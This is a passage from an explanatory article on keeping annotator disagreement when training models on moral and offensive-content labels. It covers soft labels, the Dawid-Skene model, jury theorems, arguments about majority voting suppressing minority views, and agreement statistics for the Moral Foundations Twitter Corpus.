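# Keeping annotator disagreement when training models on moral judgements

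## Annotators, labels and what happens when annotators disagree

Computer systems that judge moral content, such as a filter for abusive posts or a model that predicts whether readers will condemn an act, learn from examples that people have labelled. These people are called annotators, and each text or case they label is an item. Several annotators often label the same item, and on moral matters they frequently disagree. Dataset makers usually aggregate the answers, which means they combine them into one label, most often the majority's, and drop the rest. Perspectivism is the view that some of this disagreement is information worth keeping. Researchers who hold it keep every annotator's label and use the differences when they train and test a model.

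### One tweet, five annotators

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) used tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark each tweet as offensive or not offensive. The resulting dataset has 10,753 tweets, each labelled by five American annotators. One of the paper's examples, reworded slightly so that nobody could trace the original, reads, "#DISGUSTING #Democrats terrorize old folks just before #elections2020". Three annotators (here called A, B and C) marked it as offensive and two (D and E) did not.

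A dataset can hold this result in three forms.

| Form | Entry for the tweet |
|---|---|
| Majority label | offensive |
| Soft label (the share of annotators who chose each label) | offensive 0.6, not offensive 0.4 |
| Disaggregated labels (each annotator's label, kept separately) | A, B, C: offensive; D, E: not offensive |

Anyone with the disaggregated labels can calculate the soft label, and anyone with the soft label can find the majority label, but neither step can be reversed. The majority label is the same for this tweet as for one that all five annotators condemned. The soft label preserves the split but not who gave which label, so if D and E also dissented together on two hundred other tweets about politicians, only the disaggregated labels would show it. The soft label also doesn't show how many people answered, since 0.6 can come from five annotators or five hundred.

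Close splits were common in this dataset. The majority called 3,368 of the tweets offensive. By Leonardelli and colleagues' counts, 1,389 of those (41%) split three votes to two, while all five annotators agreed on 866 (26%). An ordinary stream of tweets would probably contain fewer close splits, because the researchers oversampled tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers had disagreed.

A training example is an item paired with a label. In supervised training, the model takes in the tweet and outputs a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures the gap between that output and the stored label, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. After many thousands of these steps, developers test the model on labelled items that they held back from training. With the majority label, the standard loss for the tweet above is −log p, where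 p is the probability that the model assigns to "offensive". This loss reaches zero only when p reaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the annotators disagreed, just as it would if they had all agreed.

Researchers ask annotators whether acts are acceptable as well as whether content is offensive. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote that the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody is in the wrong, or that they "need more information". In one anecdote the poster shut the door on a salesman after a curt "not interested", and all seven voters sided with the poster. *Scruples* also pairs 10,000 short descriptions of acts, and five annotators judged which act in each pair was less ethical. All five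 thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

A third kind of labelling draws on moral foundations theory, which explains moral differences psychologically, by how much weight people give to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Annotators mark which of these concerns a text expresses. One annotator might label the tweet about Democrats as care, because it alleges harm to old people, and another might label it as purity, because of the word "disgusting".

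These questions collect different kinds of judgement. A foundation label describes what a writer expresses, while an acceptability label is the annotator's own verdict. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged the same items either factually (does this outfit match the description?) or as a possible breach of a rule (does it violate a dress code that bans such outfits?). They were less willing to say that an item broke the rule than to say that it had the features the rule bans. Factual labels would therefore be a poor guide to how people apply the rule.

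### Why one label became the norm

Researchers took the practice of aggregating annotators' labels from tasks where it made sense and applied it to moral content. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) describes the routine computational linguists developed for tasks such as marking each word's part of speech: write guidelines, have several people label the same items, measure their agreement, settle the differences, and publish the result as a "gold standard" for scoring models. When two annotators disagree about whether a word is a verb, one of them has usually slipped or misread the guidelines, so settling the difference removes a mistake.

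Crowdsourcing added a practical reason for settling labels by vote. Researchers could now buy labels cheaply from strangers, some of whom clicked at random to earn more per hour, and a vote among several workers gave some protection. Researchers can also remove disagreement in other ways, such as training annotators more thoroughly or having them talk until they agree, but voting is the fastest and cheapest. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) found that it is also the most frequent. Voting also gives each item a single answer to treat as correct, which ordinary accuracy scores require.

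Majority voting also has a sound statistical argument behind it. Suppose that an item has a right answer and that each of five annotators finds it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 94% of the time. This result depends on the assumptions, though, and when people read a tweet differently because they hold different views of political speech, they are disputing whether it has a right answer at all. Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the word "bias". An annotator whose labels lie far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced, and someone from the community that a post attacks may understand it better than the average annotator does.

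### The Dawid and Skene model

A plain vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a better method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on a medical problem in which several doctors take a patient's history, their records differ, and nobody has the true answers to check them against.

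In their model every item has a hidden true label z, and every annotator j has a personal set of error rates. Write θⱼ(y | k) for the probability that annotator j answers y when the true label is k, and πₖ for the share of all items whose true label is k. For five annotators who answered y₁ to y₅,

P(z = k | y₁, …, y₅) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(y₁ | k) × … × θ₅(y₅ | k)

The sign ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for each possible label and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

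Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give a numerical example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* with three annotators and two categories, which can stand here for "offensive" and "not offensive". One item in five is truly offensive. Two annotators label an item "offensive" and the third labels it "not offensive". The first two are less accurate than the third. They recognise 75% and 65% of offensive items, and wrongly flag 40% and 30% of harmless ones. The third misses only 10% of offensive items and correctly labels 80% of harmless ones. Multiplying each category's base rate by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for "offensive" and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for "not offensive". After rescaling these to sum to 1, the item has an 89% chance of being harmless, even though two of the three annotators labelled it offensive.

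The annotators' error rates are unknown at the start, so an iterative procedure, the EM algorithm, estimates them together with the labels. It can begin with the majority votes as a rough guess at the truth, score each annotator against that guess, use the scores to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. This is useful when items have right answers. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for word senses, with up to 25 annotators per item, and obtained a confidence estimate for every label at less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators.

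The model assumes that each item has exactly one true label and that any other answer is an error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, summarises the consequence: differences between annotators are taken to reflect unreliable people rather than ambiguous items. Suppose that D and E think attacks on political parties are acceptable, and apply that view consistently. The model has no way to represent their view, so it will record a high rate of missed offences for both of them and give their "not offensive" votes less weight.

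The model's output is the probability that a tweet is truly offensive, while a soft label is the share of annotators who called it offensive. The two are also easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose every annotator is 80% accurate and both labels are equally common. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, the probability that it truly is offensive is 0.8. If thirty of fifty do, the odds are about a million to one. The soft label is 0.6 in both cases. Adding annotators moves the model's probability closer to 0 or 1, even when the population stays just as divided.

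### From noise to perspectives

The best-known early attack on the idea of a single true label is Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which drew on work with medical text. They asked crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". When another said that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus while antibiotics were scarce, some chose "treats" and others "prevents". Aroyo and Welty treated this split as evidence that the second sentence was vague. For each sentence, they stored the number of workers who chose each relation, effectively a soft label, and found that the pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. They also observed that stricter guidelines raised agreement partly by forcing annotators to make choices they did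 not believe in. According to a follow-up, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), researchers usually fail to capture disagreement either because they ask too few people or because they aggregate it away.

Aroyo and Welty based this argument on the claim that outside mathematics truth is entirely relative. Vague sentences about typhus are not enough evidence for such a broad claim. Perspectivism doesn't depend on it, because a person can believe that moral questions have right answers and still doubt that a three-to-two vote among annotators will find them.

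Basile shifted the focus from vague texts to differences between annotators. He called a task subjective when the judgement depends on facts about the judge as well as on the text, and held that all the annotators' opinions are correct on such tasks, including labelling offensive language. He called on dataset makers to give equal consideration to labels that stem from differing opinions and to publish every individual label, and on developers to test models of highly subjective phenomena against those individual labels. Giving differing opinions equal consideration is difficult because someone has to work out which labels stem from opinions and which from inattention.

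Basile backed the proposal with a simulation in which ten artificial annotators, in two groups with different backgrounds, labelled 1,000 artificial items. He varied how hard the items were and how often the label depended on the annotator's group. When he trained and tested a classifier on majority labels, its accuracy tracked the difficulty of the task less closely as subjectivity rose. When he trained and tested a separate classifier for each annotator and averaged the scores, the link with difficulty was much clearer. The result shows that majority labels can make difficulty and subjectivity hard to tell apart, but because Basile built the two groups into the data, it cannot show how much real disagreement has this structure.

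In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) used a still broader term, human label variation, for any plausible difference between people's labels, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real clash of views or the existence of several right answers. The term excludes slips of attention. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views cannot all hold. That choice is more contentious for moral labels than for grammatical ones, since two people who differ over whether an act was wrong may each be sure that the other is mistaken. Plank also divided existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or discarding contested items, and those that keep it by learning from the separate labels.

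Cabitza and colleagues give the fullest account of the term "perspectivism" and its weak and strong forms. Weak perspectivism means collecting many judgements on each item but still producing one label. For the tweet, a researcher might recruit twelve annotators (their suggested minimum for a statistically significant majority on a two-way question) instead of five, and store the label chosen by a qualified majority. A meeting of experts who agree on a single answer also counts, provided that everyone could speak. Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels when developers train or test the model. The simplest way is to enter the tweet in the training set five times, labelled offensive three times and not offensive twice, which requires no new software.

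Two earlier experiments on hate speech that Basile describes illustrate the weak and strong forms. In the first, he and his colleagues measured how polarised the annotators were on each item, removed the most polarised items and gave more weight to the rest. This is the weak form because it used disagreement only to clean up a dataset with one label per item. In the second, an example of the strong form, they grouped annotators by perspective, trained a classifier on each group's labels, and built an "inclusive" classifier that took account of all of them, including minority opinions. Basile reports an improvement in both cases.

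In their survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) found that a sizeable portion of perspectivist research concerns highly subjective phenomena such as toxic language. Xu and Jurgens, who organised more than 110 works, see researchers moving from estimating a hidden truth to predicting the spread of labels or individual annotators' answers. Ordinary annotation has changed less. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading venues and describe a "consensus trap", in which the search for one correct label still leads researchers to treat human disagreement as technical noise.

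## The argument that majority voting suppresses minority moral views

Some critics of majority labels are less concerned about lost information than about whose judgements are outvoted. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026), a paper about the kind of Reddit forum that supplied the *Scruples* anecdotes, calls majority voting a source of "epistemic injustice", the philosophers' term for wronging people by discounting what they know or judge. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), the review that named the trap, goes further and describes the majority vote as "a primary site of demographic discrimination". Both criticisms rest on an argument with four premises.

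1. Moral judgements differ systematically between people, so someone who dissents on one item tends to dissent in the same way on similar items.
2. A majority label deletes the smaller view, one item at a time.
3. A model that learns from these labels learns the larger view as if it were everyone's.
4. Once the model is in use, people who hold the smaller view have to live with a standard they reject.

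The argument depends on dissent being systematic. If dissent consisted of random mistakes spread evenly across annotators, voting would remove them without disadvantaging anyone in particular. *Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems* (Muscato, 2025) describes a dataset of tweets about Brexit that shows how the same people could be outvoted repeatedly. Three of its six annotators were Muslim immigrants, chosen because hate speech in such tweets targets their group, and three were researchers with Western backgrounds. If the two groups split cleanly on a tweet, it has no majority. Had the team hired one more researcher who shared the other researchers' view, the immigrants would have been outvoted on every such tweet.

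Muscato also lists how often all annotators agreed in four datasets of hateful, offensive, abusive or misogynistic language. The rate ranged from 42% of items, for tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, to 86%, for conversations between people and chatbots. A single label therefore overrules at least one annotator on 14% to 58% of items, depending on the dataset, though some of those annotators will have made mistakes.

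Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish an injustice, because almost every standard applies to some people who reject it. A forum's rule against insults, for example, binds people who enjoy insults. The critics also need to claim that it is unfair to hold people to a standard when nobody has considered their reasons for rejecting it. Voting item by item fits that description fairly well, because it removes the minority view from the dataset without anyone deciding that the view is wrong.

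### More annotators, fewer minority labels

Suppose that 30% of the annotator pool share a dissenting view, that everyone labels according to their own view, and that researchers draw annotators at random for each item. With three annotators, the dissenting view wins when two or three of them hold it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. For any odd number n of annotators,

P(dissent wins) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

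where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators out of n.

| Annotators per item | Dissent wins | Dissent appears but loses | No dissenter among the annotators | Average soft label for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 16% | 67% | 17% | 0.30 |
| 11 | 8% | 90% | 2% | 0.30 |

Hiring more annotators makes the dissenting view appear on more items but win on fewer. If the number of annotators rises from three to five, the two new annotators can reverse the result only where the vote was two to one. The dissenting view wins two to one on 18.9% of items and loses its lead if both new annotators hold the majority view, which happens on 9.3% of all items. It loses two to one on 44.1% of items and overturns the result if both new annotators dissent, which happens on only 4.0% of all items.

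This is a difficulty for weak perspectivism, which collects more judgements but still stores one label per item. With the twelve annotators that Cabitza and colleagues suggest, the dissenting view would win outright on about 4% of items. By contrast, the average soft label stays at 0.30 however many people answer, and each item's value tends to be closer to 0.30 with more annotators.

The difference carries over into training. If a share q of the labels on a large set of similar items are dissenting, and the model gives the dissenting label probability p, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. Majority labels from five annotators therefore push p towards 0.16, those from eleven towards 0.08, and soft labels towards 0.30. If the developer acts on whichever label has a probability above 0.5, the larger view prevails in all three cases. Soft labels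 preserve the minority's share in the model's output, but they leave open how much weight it should have in a decision.

Soft labels also preserve only the views in the annotator pool, which may differ a good deal from the public's. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young, and *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) gives older crowd workers as an example of a group whose views are lost in majority votes. If 30% of the public holds a view but only 10% of the pool does, that view wins the majority vote on fewer than 1% of items with five annotators, and its average soft label is 0.10.

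### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known defence of majority voting, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, uses the same arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern form. A group votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, p is greater than one half, and voters are correct independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches 1.

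If each voter's chance of being correct, p, is 0.7, majorities of three, five and eleven voters are correct 78%, 84% and 92% of the time. These are also the shares of items that the larger view wins in the table above. Adding annotators therefore reduces error if the 70% are right, but if the 30% are right, p is 0.3 and the majority of a larger group is wrong more often.

The jury theorem assumes that one alternative is correct independently of the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this its main metaphysical assumption. If there is no correct answer, then p, the probability that an annotator is right, has no meaning, and the theorem can't even be stated. Often the problem is milder, because a moral fact may exist even though people dispute it. The theorem could then still hold, but nobody could check that annotators are right more than half the time without first deciding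 which side is right, whereas a biopsy can sometimes show whether doctors who voted on a diagnosis were right.

Independence is doubtful too, even when annotators never speak to each other, because voters who share evidence, language or assumptions tend to be right or wrong together. For example, most annotators may never have come across the friendly use of a slur within the community it targets. Each of them is then likely to mislabel a post that uses the slur this way, and adding more people like them makes the wrong label more likely to win the vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend a revised theorem for voters who are competent on most questions but not all. Larger groups still do better on average under this theorem, but even very large ones remain fallible.

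A majority vote can be right or wrong if the question is what most people think. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss a version of the theorem in which the fact to be found is the majority's preference. For example, a company may want to know whether most Americans find a tweet offensive. If the public splits 70 to 30, a majority vote of five randomly chosen Americans will be correct 84% of the time. But the company would then have to present its label as a finding about opinion, and a soft label provides the same information while also estimating the size of the majority.

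### How well majority labels fit the annotators

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how closely each annotator's labels matched the majority labels for the same items. They used three datasets that keep individual labels, one on hate speech (18 annotators), one on whether a text is positive or negative (1,481) and one on emotions (82). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

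For joy, most annotators agreed with the majority label to about the same degree. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who labelled texts as positive or negative. If anything, these scores overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label and the datasets average only three to four labels per item. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that careless or confused annotators would also score low, so the cause of a low score is unclear.

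Only the positive-or-negative dataset allowed a comparison of social groups, because its annotators had reported their race, gender and politics. White annotators agreed with the majority label significantly more than Black annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.37 (p = 0.03). The differences between political moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) were not significant, nor was the difference between men and women.

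The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. It is about a fifth of one standard deviation (the groups' standard deviations are 0.26 and 0.27), so many Black annotators must have agreed with the majority more than many white annotators did. There are also small problems with the statistics. The overall test for race gave p = 0.02, just above the 0.017 threshold set by a strict correction for three tests, and its reported degrees of freedom imply 2,390 data points, although the dataset has 1,481 annotators. The annotators were also labelling texts as positive or negative, which is not a moral judgement. The study is good evidence that majority labels fit a large share of annotators badly, but weak evidence of discrimination between demographic groups.

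Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) come closer to moral content in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study of 350 chatbot conversations that people had labelled safe or unsafe. From each demographic group's labels they derived simple rules, of the form "unsafe if all of these features are present", and compared them with rules derived from the overall majority's labels. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators labelled this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

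The rules of the largest groups, such as women and white annotators, were closer to those of the overall majority, as the suppression argument predicts. But the method can only detect groups that see more danger than the majority, because a rule can only add an "unsafe" label. Oesterling and colleagues also defined each group's view by a majority vote within the group, which excludes the views of its own dissenters. They warn against using the group results to predict what any individual would say.

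Outsiders can rarely repeat such checks. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority and nine that discard disputed items. More than half of the datasets (78) report nothing about who the annotators were.

### Is majority rule a fair procedure?

Majority rule has a good claim to fairness. May's theorem, a result in social choice theory, shows that when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never makes an option do worse because it gained a vote, and lets one extra vote break a tie. If 70% of people find a post offensive, it is hard to see why the other 30% should get their way.

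The theorem concerns people who have a vote, though, and most people whose posts a filter will screen have none, because developers hire only a handful of annotators. Fleisig and colleagues observe that an election can consult the whole population while annotation usually can't, and that people differ in how much they know about a case and how much a model's decisions affect them. If a slur targets one community, counting every vote equally gives that community's members no extra say. People who lose an election also know that they lost and can campaign to reverse the result, whereas people whose views are outvoted thousands of times in a training set probably never find out.

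The objection succeeds against the view that a majority should never decide what a filter does. The filter has to remove a post or leave it up, and a vote may be a reasonable way to choose. But developers can take that vote when they set the filter's policy and still keep each annotator's label, so that the minority view is available if they later want to change the policy.

### Mistaken and hateful views

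Some dissenters have misread the post, and some see nothing wrong with abuse of immigrants because they despise immigrants. It isn't obvious why a dataset should preserve either kind of label.

Majority voting is a poor way to remove hateful views, however, because it removes whatever views are rare among the annotators. If most annotators share a prejudice, the vote discards the objections of the people that prejudice targets and records the prejudice as the correct answer. Anyone who wants to exclude hateful judgements needs a criterion other than how many annotators hold them. Fleisig and colleagues ask dataset makers to state openly, before labelling begins, how much disagreement they will accept. They argue that the limits are hard to find and even harder to contest when they emerge from aggregation instead.

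Keeping a label doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. But a developer who trains on all the labels without examining them gives hateful dissent weight in proportion to the number of annotators who expressed it, so the objection is a serious one when soft labels are used carelessly.

Annotators can also dissent by mistake. Oesterling and colleagues found annotators who marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Their labels were consistent and often in the minority, but they reflected a misunderstanding of the task rather than a particular moral view. Consistent dissent alone therefore does not establish the systematic moral difference that the argument assumes.

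### Does keeping every label presuppose moral relativism?

Moral relativism here means the view that moral judgements can be correct only relative to a person or a culture. Basile's statement that all annotators' opinions are correct on subjective tasks may lead critics to accuse perspectivists of assuming relativism. But the descriptive, uncertainty-based and political reasons for keeping annotators' differing labels do not depend on it.

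The descriptive reason for keeping disagreement is that it gives an accurate record of what people think. If three of five annotators call a tweet offensive, a record of that split is true whatever the moral facts are. A sociologist who thinks one side is plainly wrong would still want the real numbers. This reason is the easiest to accept, but it doesn't establish what a model should do with the record.

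Someone who believes in moral facts can also treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. If careful people divide three to two over whether an act was wrong, a model that gives one answer with near certainty is overconfident. In the Dawid and Skene model, the doubt vanishes as more people answer, because the model assumes that annotators err independently. Real annotators share cultures and assumptions, so thirty votes for one side are much weaker evidence than thirty independent votes would be. The doubt should therefore persist, but the soft label doesn't measure it.

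The political reason concerns how people who disagree can live under common rules. Fleisig and colleagues cite the philosophical point that people in a society with freedom of thought will keep disagreeing about central moral questions but can still find fair terms of cooperation. A religious believer and an atheist may each think the other badly mistaken, yet both may want the other's beliefs officially recorded before anyone writes a rule that binds them both.

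Relativism would weaken the suppression argument. The claim that deleting minority views is unjust is a moral judgement, and its defenders want it to hold even for dataset makers who disagree with it. People can also believe in correct moral answers without thinking that those answers exist independently of human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a society could construct its moral facts, for example through norms its members already share, and that a jury theorem could then apply to those facts as long as they were in place before the vote.

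### Valette's criticism

Valette's ethical objection to perspectivism, in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024), concerns annotators' working conditions. He argues that annotation is organised like a production line. A project manager writes the instructions, a curator checks the output, and annotators with no view of the whole project repeat a small task for little pay, sometimes on a stream of abusive text. The Perspectivist Manifesto, an online statement by researchers in the movement, objects to aggregation because it destroys annotators' opinions, but it doesn't object to the job itself and mentions the poor pay in a footnote. In Valette's view, perspectivism makes discrimination measurable but does nothing to fight it.

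The complaint about working conditions is fair, but it applies at least as much to datasets with majority labels, so it gives no reason to prefer them. It is a stronger objection when it concerns what the labels mean, because bad conditions can produce variation, as Valette points out. An annotator who is tired, hungry or worried may label differently from one who isn't, so some apparent moral dissent could be the result of exhaustion.

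He objects on methodological grounds that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. A label shows what an annotator honestly felt on reading a text, and in his view perspectivists treat this fact about the annotator as a truth about the text. He calls this a "subjectivist relativism" akin to the postmodern idea that there are many equal truths, which he links to post-truth politics and pseudoscience. The criticism applies to Aroyo and Welty, who did present their method as a new theory of truth. It has little force against the descriptive reason for keeping labels, because anyone who wants to know how people judge a tweet needs their sincere answers and does not have to call them true.

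Valette would prefer researchers to do much less annotation. He proposes that they build collections of texts deliberately, record the author, genre and context of each text, and describe the collections with statistical tools developed in the humanities. He also wants broader labels, or labels that come with the material, such as the rating attached to a review. For hate speech, he suggests collecting all the tweets of an author known to be a habitual hater, which would spare annotators the distress of reading and labelling thousands of hateful messages one by one. But someone would still have to decide who counts as a habitual hater, and people who disagree about single tweets will probably disagree about that too.

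## How far people agree when they label moral content

The more often annotators disagree, the more a majority label leaves out. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way, but it is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose two people each mark the moral concern of purity in 9% of a set of tweets, and their labels match on 90% of the tweets. If each had marked 9% at random, their labels would still have matched on about 84%.

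Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each used every label as often as before but at random. In the example, Pₑ = 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.836, so κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39.

In every 100 tweets, both of these annotators mark purity in four, each marks it alone in another five, and neither marks it in 86. When one marks purity, the other also marks it four times in nine. Nearly all of their agreement comes from tweets in which neither marks purity. If each had marked half of the tweets and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

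### Many annotators and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number by comparing every pair who labelled the same item. The tweet about Democrats, which three annotators called offensive and two did not, has ten such pairs. Four of them match (three pairs among A, B and C, and the pair D and E), so the tweet's agreement is 0.4. Pₒ is the average of this figure over all items. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all labels in the dataset. Different people can label different items, but the standard formula requires the same number of labels for each item.

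Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. It measures disagreement instead of agreement, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gives it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For unordered labels, Dₒ is the share of mismatched pairs within items, and Dₑ is the share of mismatches among pairs drawn at random from all the labels. Items can have different numbers of labels, because alpha uses only the pairs that exist. Researchers can also weight disagreements in alpha so that "slightly wrong" against "very wrong" counts less than "fine" against "very wrong". All three coefficients use the same scale and are negative when people agree less often than chance predicts.

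### The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus

The standard dataset for moral foundations is the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020). It has 35,108 tweets in seven sets: six on All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the 2015 Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo, and one from earlier research on hate speech. Trained undergraduates marked each tweet for ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations, or marked it as non-moral. Most tweets have three or four annotators. Hoover and colleagues count 13 annotators in all, while Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, count 23.

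Hoover and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for each label and topic. Their published column for the whole corpus repeats the Hurricane Sandy column in every cell, so the table below shows the seven topics instead. It also includes the paper's prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa. With two possible answers, this equals 2Pₒ − 1, which is kappa with chance agreement fixed at one half.

| Label | Kappa, median of seven topics | Kappa, lowest to highest | Adjusted kappa, median |
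|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harm | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.03 to 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cheating | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Betrayal | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Authority | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Subversion | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Degradation | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.28 | 0.88 |

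Measured by ordinary kappa, annotators agreed most on care, fairness and their corresponding vices (about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement) and least on the other three foundations (about a fifth). Agreement was highest on purity when measured by adjusted kappa. Hoover and colleagues fairly describe the ordinary kappas as relatively low and the adjusted ones as reasonably high.

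However, adjusted kappa can be high simply because annotators rarely use a label. On the hate speech tweets, the adjusted kappa for purity is 0.98, but only six of nearly 5,000 tweets were marked for purity by at least half of their annotators. If no annotator had ever marked purity, the adjusted kappa would have been 1. The ordinary kappa is 0.10, which is a better guide for a researcher interested in purity.

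In 2026, Ren and colleagues recomputed agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which suits a dataset where the number of labels per tweet ranges from three to eight. They treated each foundation as one question with three possible answers (virtue, vice or absent). Agreement was low to moderate for every foundation and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness, the same order as in the 2020 kappas. They take this as a sign that those three foundations are more subjective, and cite psychology research which found that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer people endorse the others.

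Rarity could also explain some of the gap. In Ren and colleagues' count, annotators marked care, as virtue or vice, in 20% of their labels, authority and loyalty in 14% each, and purity in 9%. Suppose two annotators each notice 80% of the tweets that really express a concern and wrongly mark 5% of the rest. If a fifth of the tweets express it, each annotator marks 20% of them and kappa is 0.56. At a marking rate of 14%, kappa is 0.49. If only one tweet in twenty expresses it, each marks about 9% and kappa is 0.33, even though their error rates haven't changed. Rarity alone could therefore account for a large gap between care and purity, but probably not for all of the gap between care and authority or loyalty.

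Kappa also varies with the topic, even when the same people do the labelling. Label counts per annotator in Álvarez and Araque's *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters* (2024) show that the five students who labelled the Black Lives Matter tweets included everyone who labelled the All Lives Matter and election tweets. For all the foundations together, kappa was 0.38 on Black Lives Matter, 0.29 on the election and 0.16 on All Lives Matter. On All Lives Matter, the annotators barely agreed beyond chance about whether a tweet was moral at all (kappa 0.02).

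### What the coefficients leave out

For authority in the hate speech tweets, kappa was −0.10 and the adjusted kappa was 0.57. The adjusted figure means that pairs of annotators agreed 78.5% of the time. Nearly all of these tweets had three annotators. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the annotators must have split on about 32% of the tweets. Yet two or more annotators marked authority in only 29 tweets. If the published figures are right, just one of the three annotators marked authority in each of roughly 1,600 tweets.

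The outvoted annotator could have been the same person each time, someone with a much broader idea of authority than the other two, or each of the three could have been outvoted at different times. Fleiss' kappa would be identical in both cases because it doesn't depend on who gave which label. If it was always the same person, majority voting discarded one consistent reading about 1,600 times. Only the disaggregated labels would show which explanation is correct.

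Hoover and colleagues counted a tie as a majority, so they kept a label if two of four annotators chose it. In the election tweets, 2,979 of the moral labels kept under this rule were on tweets with an even number of annotators, and 61% of those labels were ties. The aggregated data therefore has a plain "yes" for many labels that half of the annotators didn't choose.

All 13 annotators were students at the University of Southern California, and ten placed themselves on the liberal side of politics. Their own average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, were 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. The coefficients describe agreement within this group, and a more varied group might well agree less.

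### Reddit comments, rules of thumb and anecdotes

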